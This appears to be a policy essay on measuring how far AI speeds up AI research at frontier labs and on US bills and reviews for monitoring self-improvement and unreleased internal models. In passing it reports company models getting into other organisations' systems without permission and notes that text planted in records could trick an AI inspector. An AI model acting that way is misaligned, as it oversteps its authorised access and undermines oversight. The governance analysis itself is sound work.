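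Anthropic also cites evidence about the quality of Claude's research. In one experiment, agents studied whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in around a week. The agents designed their own experiments, shared their findings with one another and reached 97%.

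The agents spent a cumulative 800 hours on this, perhaps ten times as long as the two researchers did. They used about $18,000 of computing power, or about $22 an hour, which is cheap compared with a researcher's time. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A result has to transfer to models of that size before a company can use it to improve its next model.

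Anthropic also tested research judgement by collecting 129 moments from early 2026 at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It gave models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

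In all of these cases, the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. At these rates, a model would beat researchers on more than half of their decisions only if the researchers chose badly more than two thirds of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% is encouraging evidence about the trend, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview should have been choosing the experiments.

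OpenAI's figures are similarly uneven. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company's agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). OpenAI says people are still central to AI development.

How much time a 46% success rate saves depends on how long it takes to catch and fix the failures. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and delegating it takes 45 minutes, including writing instructions and checking the result. If the researcher has to redo every failed task from scratch, the average time is about 2.4 hours, only 1.3 times as fast. If checking takes a minute or a failed attempt is still half useful, the gain is much larger. The same success rate therefore saves more time on training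 code with automatic tests than on an analysis that someone has to read closely.

In September OpenAI said that its "research intern" could do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, according to ABC News. Agents working alone completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. The intern works under human direction, so part of its apparent advantage may come from the people who define its tasks and correct its work.

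According to ABC News, Elon Musk also said in March that people were playing a steadily smaller part in improving the Grok models of his company xAI. His statement is vaguer than the figures from Anthropic or OpenAI and cannot be compared with them without a measure of how much people still do.

### From faster tasks to faster research

AI could do many tasks much faster and still speed up research as a whole only moderately. In computing, this is known as Amdahl's law. If p is the share of working time that goes into the tasks AI speeds up, and AI makes those tasks s times as fast, then:

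overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI makes 60% of research work ten times faster and leaves the other 40% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 hours would then take 46, with 6 hours for the first part and 40 for the second, so it would go about 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the project would go only 2.5 times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share runs ten times faster | Limit if AI does it instantly |
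|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

This arithmetic supports both sides of the debate. It explains why impressive results on individual tasks have not made the companies ten times as fast, and why better coding agents alone can't do so. But each additional 10% of the work that is automated adds more to the overall speed-up than the last. Going from 60% to 70% adds about 0.5 to the speed-up factor, while going from 90% to 100% adds 4.7. A company could automate its research at a steady rate and see most of the acceleration at the very end.

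Anthropic argues that, on a conservative reading of its evidence, the acceleration would compound even if Claude never developed good research taste. People would spend most of their time on the "single-digit fraction" of the work that sets the direction, and Claude would do the rest. By Amdahl's law, if that fraction were 5%, compounding could make research at most 20 times as fast, even if Claude did the other 95% instantly. Improvements to Claude could raise that limit only if they also helped people set the direction faster.

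The formula treats research as one task after another, so it underestimates the speedup when people can plan the next experiment while the last one runs. It also counts only labour, not the time spent waiting for chips. Additional AI researchers can't shorten that wait, and they may lengthen it if they propose more experiments than the company can run.

### Estimates of the research speed-up

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in an August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR's later estimate from inside the company was similar, at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3.

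These estimates don't necessarily contradict the fourfold gain that staff reported in March, because they measure different things. Staff estimated their own output, and in the growth model with λ at 0.6, a fourfold increase in research labour makes progress only about 2.3 times as fast. If staff overestimated the benefit by about a third, the increase would be threefold and progress would be about 1.9 times as fast, which fits METR's estimate well. The match is only rough support for either figure, since another value of λ would give a different result.

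By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, and that AI was automating some components while people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) cites as evidence that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

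The index is the better of these two measures because it tracks how fast models improve. If AI had doubled the pace of research, the index should have started rising faster, unless something else had slowed the company at the same time. The 88% figure shows only that people took part. It could include both changes that needed one sentence of guidance and changes that needed a day of human work.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in both the quality of the latest models and the speed of their release (reported in Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The company had released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November.

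Both accounts could be true. Kavukcuoglu seems to have used the term loosely, for AI that helps researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find errors, and did not claim that the loop runs on its own. AI could help a great deal with these tasks while other parts of the research limited the overall pace. The situation may also have changed between the work that the October report covers and the interview.

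The two accounts are harder to reconcile on what caused the recent gains. Argon scored above the long-term trend on Google's index, and in October the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment. The October account deserves more weight because it includes a measure of progress over time, which the interview apparently did not. Four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of faster research, because a company can develop several versions of a model at the same time and release them one after another.

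In November, OpenAI published a broader set of measures, grouped into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs include how much its staff use agents, how the cost of that use compares with human labour, and where researchers spend their time. The process measures cover research activity and researchers' own views of AI. The outputs include lines of code changed, the number of experiments and a capability index.

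Organising the evidence this way is useful because it can show where a gain disappears. If spending on agents and the number of experiments both rise steeply while the capability index keeps rising at its old pace, the extra experiments are probably either adding little or finding improvements that would otherwise have become harder to find. Spending alone is a poor guide to what the agents contribute. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 of coding-agent computing a day, but that figure only shows how much the company expects from the agents.

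### Other causes of faster progress

A company's models can improve faster for reasons other than AI doing research. The company may have bought more chips, hired more people, or trained its models on tasks that resemble the tests. All three have been common, and they often happen together because a company that raises money spends it on all of them.

An invented example shows the size of the distortion. A company's capability index rises by 12 points in one year and 18 in the next, so progress appears to be 1.5 times as fast. Each doubling of training compute adds 3 points, and the company doubles its compute twice in the first year and three times in the second. Compute therefore accounts for 6 of the 12 points in the first year and 9 of the 18 in the second, and better methods account for the rest.

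The company also had 50% more researchers in the second year. With λ at 0.6, the extra researchers alone would have made research on methods about 1.28 times as fast, enough to raise those 6 points to 7.7. Only the remaining 1.3 points could be due to AI. AI would then have made that research about 1.18 times as fast, rather than the headline 1.5 times.

The estimate of 1.18 could also be too low. If ideas had become harder to find in the second year, progress would have slowed without AI, so AI's true contribution would be larger. Google's steady index has the same problem, since a straight line might mean that AI contributed little or that it contributed just enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. Google's finding is good evidence against a runaway at that time, but weaker evidence that AI made no difference.

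Companies could separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute by measuring how much compute they need to reach a fixed level of ability. If a new training run reaches last year's score with a quarter of the compute, the methods have become four times as efficient. Companies would also have to record how much compute their researchers used for experiments, because more experiments can lead to better methods without any help from AI.

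Detecting whether a company has trained a model for the test requires a different check, using new tasks. If the model has improved on a familiar benchmark but not on new tasks of the same kind, the company has probably got better at preparing for the benchmark. New tasks from the company's real work are particularly useful, since models do much worse on them than on benchmarks.

The most direct way to isolate the effect of AI is an experiment. A company could randomly assign some projects to use its newest model and others to use an older one, give both groups the same number of chips, and compare how much each group's results improved the next training run. Few companies would want to handicap their own projects, and in METR's follow-up, developers were reluctant to give up AI even for single tasks. But using an older model would hold a project back less than using no AI, and the experiment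 would test whether the newer model helps more, which matters most for compounding.

### Is the speed-up itself rising?

The closest published example of such an experiment is METR's pilot study, in which people with Fable 5 were about 1.8 times as fast at speeding up a script as people with Opus 4.6. But participants worked towards a goal someone else had set, with an automatic measure of success, and AI is strongest at that kind of work. By Amdahl's law, if half of all research became 1.8 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, research as a whole would be only about 1.3 times as fast.

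In 2023, Anthropic's staff used chatbots mainly for short pieces of code, so AI can't have made their research much faster. If AI now makes their research nearly twice as fast overall, the newer models must be helping more than the older ones did. This doesn't prove that the gains compound, because most of the improvement in the models could have come from larger training runs and human ideas. A company that bought a better model from a competitor every year would also see its speed-up rise, even though its own research hadn't caused the increase.

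To establish compounding, the company would need evidence that researchers' use of one model made the next model better than it would otherwise have been, and that this additional improvement sped up later research. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports the first claim, since it attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI assistance. The pilot study supports the second, but only for one task, and it did not separate out the part of Fable 5's improvement that was due to earlier AI help.

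The evidence is compatible with weak compounding at Anthropic, but it can't establish how strong the effect is or whether it is growing. The company's August statement and METR's estimate for October don't provide a trend, because different people made them with different methods. To measure a trend, METR would have to repeat its assessment with the same method. Even then, the range of possible values is so wide that a rise from 1.9 to 2.2 could be measurement error.

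The small number of model generations is also a limitation. With only two estimates, readers can't tell a one-time jump from a steady rise, and a third might still be misleading if the company had bought many more chips in between. Waiting for a clear trend could take a year or more at the current pace. If the speed-up were growing fast, the company would make a great deal of progress during that time.

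### Why rival views can fit the same data

People who disagree about how AI will progress often agree on these figures. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, brought experts together to discuss how far AI could automate AI research. Its report, *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), found no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. The report warns that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because the views rest on different assumptions about how AI research works.

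A company would report the same overall speed-up of 1.9 whether AI made every part of research 1.9 times as fast or made 53% of the work ten times as fast and left the other 47% unchanged. In the first case, a better model might speed up everything further. In the second, research can never become more than about 2.1 times as fast as it was without AI, unless AI learns to do the work that people still do.

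People who think research consists mostly of running many experiments will expect the remaining 47% to shrink as models improve. Anthropic takes this view, saying that most progress is incremental and that AI may acquire research taste as it acquired the ability to explain jokes. Others think progress depends on rare insights, and they will expect the 47% to include the part that matters most. Both groups would have predicted that AI would take over coding and well-defined experiments first, as it has.

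Two experts quoted by ABC News disagree about whether AI is moving toward fully autonomous research. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks Anthropic's charts show steady progress toward it, which he calls "extremely scary". John Thickstun says that past attempts to have AI models train and improve new systems produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthropic's charts can't settle this, because a rising share of AI-led research fits both views until AI either takes over choosing research directions or repeatedly fails to.

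A more useful measure might be how the time people spend on each part of research changes from one model to the next. OpenAI already measures where its researchers spend their time. If coding time falls almost to zero while the hours spent choosing and interpreting experiments stay the same, that supports those who expect a bottleneck. If those hours also fall and the quality of the choices does not decline, that supports those who expect an acceleration. However, a fall in hours could also mean that people have stopped checking the AI's work carefully.

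CSET concludes from the disagreement that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, but that collecting such indicators more systematically would still give a much clearer picture. At the time of its report, the information came almost entirely from what companies chose to publish. They have published much more since, partly because Anthropic's September figures encouraged competitors to share similar ones. But *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still described an October report on the companies' efforts to build self-improving AI as "a rare look".

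## How would reviews have to change to detect it?

To detect recursive self-improvement, reviewers would have to examine a company's ongoing research, including its work with models it does not plan to release. A review before release covers one finished model, but self-improvement happens when one model helps build the next.

Suppose a company releases model A in January and model D in September. In between, it trains models B and C and uses them only for its own research. A reviewer who tests A and D sees a large jump in ability, but can't tell whether it came mostly from using B and C in the research or from hiring more people and buying more chips. The reviewer also sees the jump only after it has happened.

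*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) lists four steps in self-improvement: proposing, implementing, evaluating and integrating changes. A reviewer could ask a company whether people or models carry out each step, and how that has changed since the last review. Testing the finished model can't show this, because a model may be able to evaluate changes to training code while people at the company still do it, or the company may have handed the job to a model that does it badly.

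### Models that companies keep to themselves

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models, some of them unreleased, had got into other organisations' systems without permission. Senator Banks wrote about these incidents on 5 August to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department helps run the review framework (*Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). Banks argued that the government can rely on tests before release for most products, but that AI oversight must also cover "powerful internal or undisclosed models". He took the phrase "undisclosed models" from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, which had written that existing policy doesn't address them.

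In June, Banks asked the government to include self-improvement in voluntary tests of models. In August he also asked what companies do with models that only their staff can use, which is closer to the problem. He wanted to know when companies expect AI to speed up AI research substantially, how the government could prepare for the risks of research agents that work inside those companies, and which information about undisclosed models matters most to national security.

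Banks asked how a "FINRA for AI" might deal with such models. FINRA is the private body that oversees US stockbrokers under a federal regulator's supervision. It examines firms whether or not they are launching a product, and monitoring AI research would require the same. However, the industry pays for FINRA, so an AI version would need strong federal supervision to avoid the weakness of auditors chosen by the companies they audit.

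A coalition of advocacy groups went further in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signers, who ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, wanted mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". A review before internal deployment could catch a model before the company uses it to develop its successor.

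Internal deployment is harder to date than a release, though. A company might give a half-trained model to ten researchers, then to a hundred, and then connect it to its main codebase. A law would have to specify which of these steps counts as deployment. OpenAI's procedure suggests this is possible, since the company already requires a safety review when a model moves from research to staff use.

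State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, a California bill from 7 December, would put a waiting period at about the same point. It would delay the use of new models in AI research and limit the share of computing power that companies can devote to that research, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz endorses the bill as a way to slow progress but expects some very good objections to its main provisions.

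### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

The federal bill that deals most directly with monitoring is much milder. George Whitesides (D-California) and Pat Harrigan (R-North Carolina) introduced the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) in the House on 27 August. It would amend the law that governs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Commerce Department's testing centre.

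One clause of the bill would have NIST's director assess trends in what AI systems can do, including their ability to carry out AI research autonomously. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a statement from Whitesides's office, the sponsors describe this as an instruction to the testing centre. The bill's formal title is weaker and refers only to authorising "certain assessments", while the text assigns the work to the director without mentioning the centre. The bill doesn't require the director to publish the assessments or send them to Congress.

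The next clause concerns NIST's agreements to test frontier models before deployment. NIST could not enter into such an agreement unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how far AI had helped to develop the model under test. The bill gives three examples of what officials could request:

- any measure of this that the company already keeps in the ordinary course of business
- an estimate of how much the AI did without human review
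- an explanation of how the company made that estimate.

The estimate of unreviewed work is the most valuable of these because it bears on loop closure, which tests of a model can't measure. The explanation would let officials judge whether the estimate is reliable. The clause would be easy to follow because it relies on measures that companies already keep, but those measures differ. Anthropic, for instance, tracks the share of research that Claude leads, while Google has reported the share of code changes that need a person. Officials could follow each company over time but could not easily compare companies with each other.

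The disclosures would also be retrospective. If a company submitted a model in May, they would cover the work that went into that model, perhaps over the previous winter. Officials would learn what the company had since done with the model only when it submitted the successor for testing. But the clause covers the contribution of any AI system, released or not. In the earlier example, officials testing model D could ask how B and C had contributed to building it, so they would still learn about the unreleased models, though late.

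The last clause would require every such evaluation to test whether the model can do AI research autonomously. The testing centre ran tests of this kind in 2024, and the bill would make them a fixed part of its work under new agreements, whoever was in charge. The bill doesn't specify which tests to use or what score should cause concern.

The bill's main limitation is that it would affect only developers that sign testing agreements, since it works by barring NIST from accepting an agreement without these terms. Harrigan's office stressed that participation would remain voluntary and that companies would face no new regulatory mandates, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. A company that disliked the terms could refuse to sign, and the centre might then also lose its chance to test the company's models for cyber and biological risks. The bill appears not to change existing agreements,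 and it doesn't cover the classified reviews in which the National Security Agency takes part. It sets no threshold, provides no money and gives nobody the power to delay a model or stop research.

The House sent the bill to its science committee, according to ourcongress.app's *H.R. 10180* (2026). In September a tracking page for the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* listed Harrigan as its only cosponsor and showed no recorded votes. This and the other federal bills described here will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Whitesides and Harrigan proposed monitoring recursive self-improvement more than three months before December's draft SAFE AI Act, although Hashim, Irwin and Ford call that draft the first bill to address it directly.

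### Compulsory reviews and audits

OpenAI proposed in June that the testing centre should evaluate every frontier model before release, whether or not the developer agreed. The centre and the companies would also work together on ways to measure self-improvement. But the centre could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so an understaffed centre would have little effect.

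The Monitoring Act shows that a law can require companies to hand over evidence before experts agree on how to interpret it. Fatima Faisal Khan, who analysed the proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, therefore goes too far when she objects that a duty to monitor recursive self-improvement can't yet bind anyone because nobody has agreed on a way to measure it. Her objection about timing is stronger. OpenAI wants the federal rules to replace state laws such as California's. If Congress cancelled those laws before the federal methods were ready, officials could lose the reports on internal use that they already receive.

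Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed a tougher programme in September 2025. Under their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025, reproduced in the legislation database AGORA), the Energy Department would run classified tests. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights. The penalty for refusing would be at least $1 million a day.

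The bill defines a developer to include anyone who takes steps to start a training run, so officials could seek information long before a release, probably including information about models meant for internal use. Within 360 days, the department would have to report its findings to Congress, including findings on models' ability to automate AI development, and recommend permanent rules. It would also have to prepare options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation. Yet the bill doesn't let the department stop a model that does badly in the tests. It forbids deployment only by companies that don't take part, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company.

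Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Republican and a Democrat, relied more on auditors in their June draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). According to ArcaMax, large developers would have to hire government-licensed organisations to check them twice a year, and the rules would cover catastrophic risk from internal use. The testing centre would also track progress towards "key milestones in advanced artificial intelligence" in the United States and among its competitors. Automated AI research could be one of those milestones, but the draft leaves the choice open. Cybersecurity Dive reported that some Democrats objected to the draft's limits on state laws, while some Republicans feared it would harm innovation.

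In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the parts about frontier models into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The largest developers would have to give a licensed auditor access to unredacted records at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. That access would let the auditor follow changes in a company's research between releases, but the auditor's task would be to judge whether the company had done enough about catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same terms as California's law, so a speed-up in research alone would not count.

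The FRONTIER Act could also miss a company that only does research. Its audit requirement applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Even the lower tier, in which developers must publish a safety framework, requires $50 million in revenue. A company that was funded by investors and used its models only for its own research would fall below both revenue thresholds, even though nobody outside the company would be using its models or learning what they could do.

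Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require companies to report a model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" the development of advanced AI. The bill was introduced in June and covers models that companies use only internally, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a paper by Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) from the think tank Institute for Progress. The words "when unprompted" could defeat the purpose of the requirement, because companies tell their models to do research. On a strict reading, a company would not have to report a model that automated a whole laboratory on instruction.

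### Pacing and verification

In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Whitesides presents the Monitoring Act as a direct response. But the bill would only provide for collecting information, while the employees want governments to be able to control the speed of the research.

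Fist and colleagues point out that the statement gives no specific justification for its claims and could cover many different policies. They suggest a narrower version of pacing. Officials would first specify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and chips from that research into safety work or products that use existing models. Under this approach, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

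For now, Fist and colleagues mostly recommend preparation. They want companies to publish far more about their research, including how often people review each type of task and how much better the internal models are than the public ones. They oppose making these disclosures compulsory, and would reserve legal requirements for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and documents setting out how models should behave. Companies could therefore choose whether to disclose the most useful evidence of self-improvement, and a company that was accelerating sharply would have the most reason to withhold it.

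International limits would also require verification, because each country would gain by secretly continuing while the others slowed down. Fist and colleagues describe several methods. Meters could record a data centre's power use, which tends to rise and fall in large, coordinated peaks during training and stay lower and steadier when finished models are running. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of the data centre's work to check that it matches what the operator declared. A trusted AI could read confidential records, report only whether the operator had complied with the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

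Power meters would be better at checking a limit on training than a limit on automated research. An AI agent that designs experiments is a model that has already been trained, so its power use could look much like that of a model answering customers. To tell them apart, an inspector would need to know what the model was working on. The AI inspector could in principle find out, but an operator might trick it with text planted in the records. None of these methods is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them.

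Britain has proposed a looser agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which it will seek during its G20 presidency in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), the compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The proposal is too general to show whether the disclosures would include how much research AI systems do without review. If they did, governments would have a common way to watch for self-improvement.

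| Proposal | Would companies have to take part? | Would it cover models they never release? | Could officials stop research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | No | Only if they helped to build a model under test | No |
| OpenAI's proposal | Yes | Not in the centre's evaluations before release | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Yes | Probably, from the start of training | No |
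| FRONTIER Act | Yes, above certain sizes | Yes, through audits and reports | Yes, if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Institute for Progress | Partly | Yes, if companies publish the information | Not yet, but it wants plans for shifting resources |
| Manchester Compact | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

### Secrets, staff and misleading figures

Companies may object that these disclosures would expose trade secrets. Fist and colleagues reply that frontier companies in the United States and China probably already know most of the general technical facts, and that the public interest in how far a company has automated its research outweighs commercial concerns. They accept that details of new breakthroughs should stay confidential. The risk also depends on what officials collect. If a competitor saw what share of experiments ran without human review, it would learn little about how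 to train a model. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is riskier, because a government copy of a model's weights would give spies another place to steal them from.

Companies could also withhold too much by calling it confidential. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer would write its own public report and decide what to remove. Faisal Khan suggests that the developer file an unredacted version with a regulator and that someone else settle disputes over the redactions. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that a company can let outsiders examine its research without publishing everything they see.

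The testing centre's $10 million a year would not pay for much of this. Fist and colleagues recommend at least $84 million a year and a staff of 184, some of whom would work inside the AI companies. The America First Policy Institute suggests $50 million to $100 million. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would provide $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These sums are small for the government, and the centre would have only a few companies to watch. Faisal Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and thinks government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

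Money won't solve the whole problem. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This affects tests more than records, because a benchmark becomes useless once every model passes it, while a record of who proposed an experiment and who approved the result stays informative.

Companies might also report figures that are true but misleading. If a law required them to report how much AI work no person reviews, a company could assign one employee to approve 1,000 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day. That employee would have less than half a minute for each change, but the company could truthfully report that a person had reviewed everything. The Monitoring Act would give officials some protection, since they could ask how the company made its estimate. They could also request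 the time spent on each review, or check a random sample of changes for mistakes that a careful reader would have caught.

Measures that a company already uses to run its business are harder to distort, because its managers would be misleading themselves too. But once officials attach consequences to a measure, the company has a reason to keep a second measure for internal use. Employees would probably know about the second one, so whistleblower protection matters here. Fist and colleagues support a separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would strengthen this protection.

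### China and developers outside the system

Reporting would take American companies little time, since the leading ones already collect much of the information. This addresses critics' worry that regulation would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. Reporting would also be worth doing even if China did nothing similar, which is the test Banks set for policies towards China. In his August letter, he suggests raising undisclosed models with Chinese officials and looking for measures that either meet this test or let each side verify what the other does.

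The objection is much stronger against limits on research. Fist and colleagues accept that limits enforced only in the United States could put its companies at a disadvantage, which is why they want to develop verification first. Competing companies that agreed to slow down together could also break antitrust law. Banks and the Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July that would let companies share information about security risks and jointly delay or limit the deployment of dangerous models, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), a statement from Schiff's office. If "deployment" means release to customers, as it does in the FRONTIER Act, the bill might not cover an agreement to slow down research.

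American testing agreements cannot show what happens inside Chinese laboratories. Fist and colleagues would leave that to intelligence agencies, which could collect information on Chinese companies' executives, researchers and computer systems. They might learn that a company had handed most of its research to AI, but they would rarely get figures as good as those an American company could supply.

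The testing centre can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download them, but the models don't come with a record of how much AI helped to build them. Anyone with enough chips can also use them for AI research. Monitoring is still manageable because few organisations have enough chips to run millions of AI researchers and the experiments they propose. Officials would miss small users, but those users would also be the least able to set off a rapid acceleration. This argument would be weaker if AI research came to need much less computing power.

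### What an agency could do with a positive finding

Under the Monitoring Act, the testing centre would have no power to respond if it concluded that a company's research was accelerating and that people were reviewing less and less of it. In January 2024, the government used the Defense Production Act to force the leading AI companies to report on their work, according to Fist and colleagues. Officials proposed making the reports a standing requirement that September, but never finished the rule. Compulsory reporting may therefore be possible without a new law, though it would only provide information.

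The FRONTIER Act would come closest to creating a usable power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or for a renewable 90 days on a full finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This would be more predictable than the improvised restrictions of June. But the Secretary would probably lose if the evidence showed only that research had become three times as fast, without linking that to a specific disaster.

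Other legislators want to give the government broader powers. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

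Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna plans to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. The ban's effect would depend heavily on how it defined self-improving AI. If it covered only research without any human involvement, a company could comply by keeping one person in the process.

Congress is not close to choosing among these ideas. In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* described a lack of consensus and Trump's opposition to regulation. The bills are also scattered among committees. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a single committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research.

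A finding would probably be uncertain, so officials would need responses short of a shutdown. They could ask for monthly figures instead of occasional ones, place staff inside the company, or require better protection for its model weights. These steps would do little harm if the finding turned out to be wrong. Fist and colleagues want the testing centre to agree on guidelines with the companies in advance, including how much human oversight automated research needs and what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. If research accelerated quickly, the government might not have time to write these guidelines.
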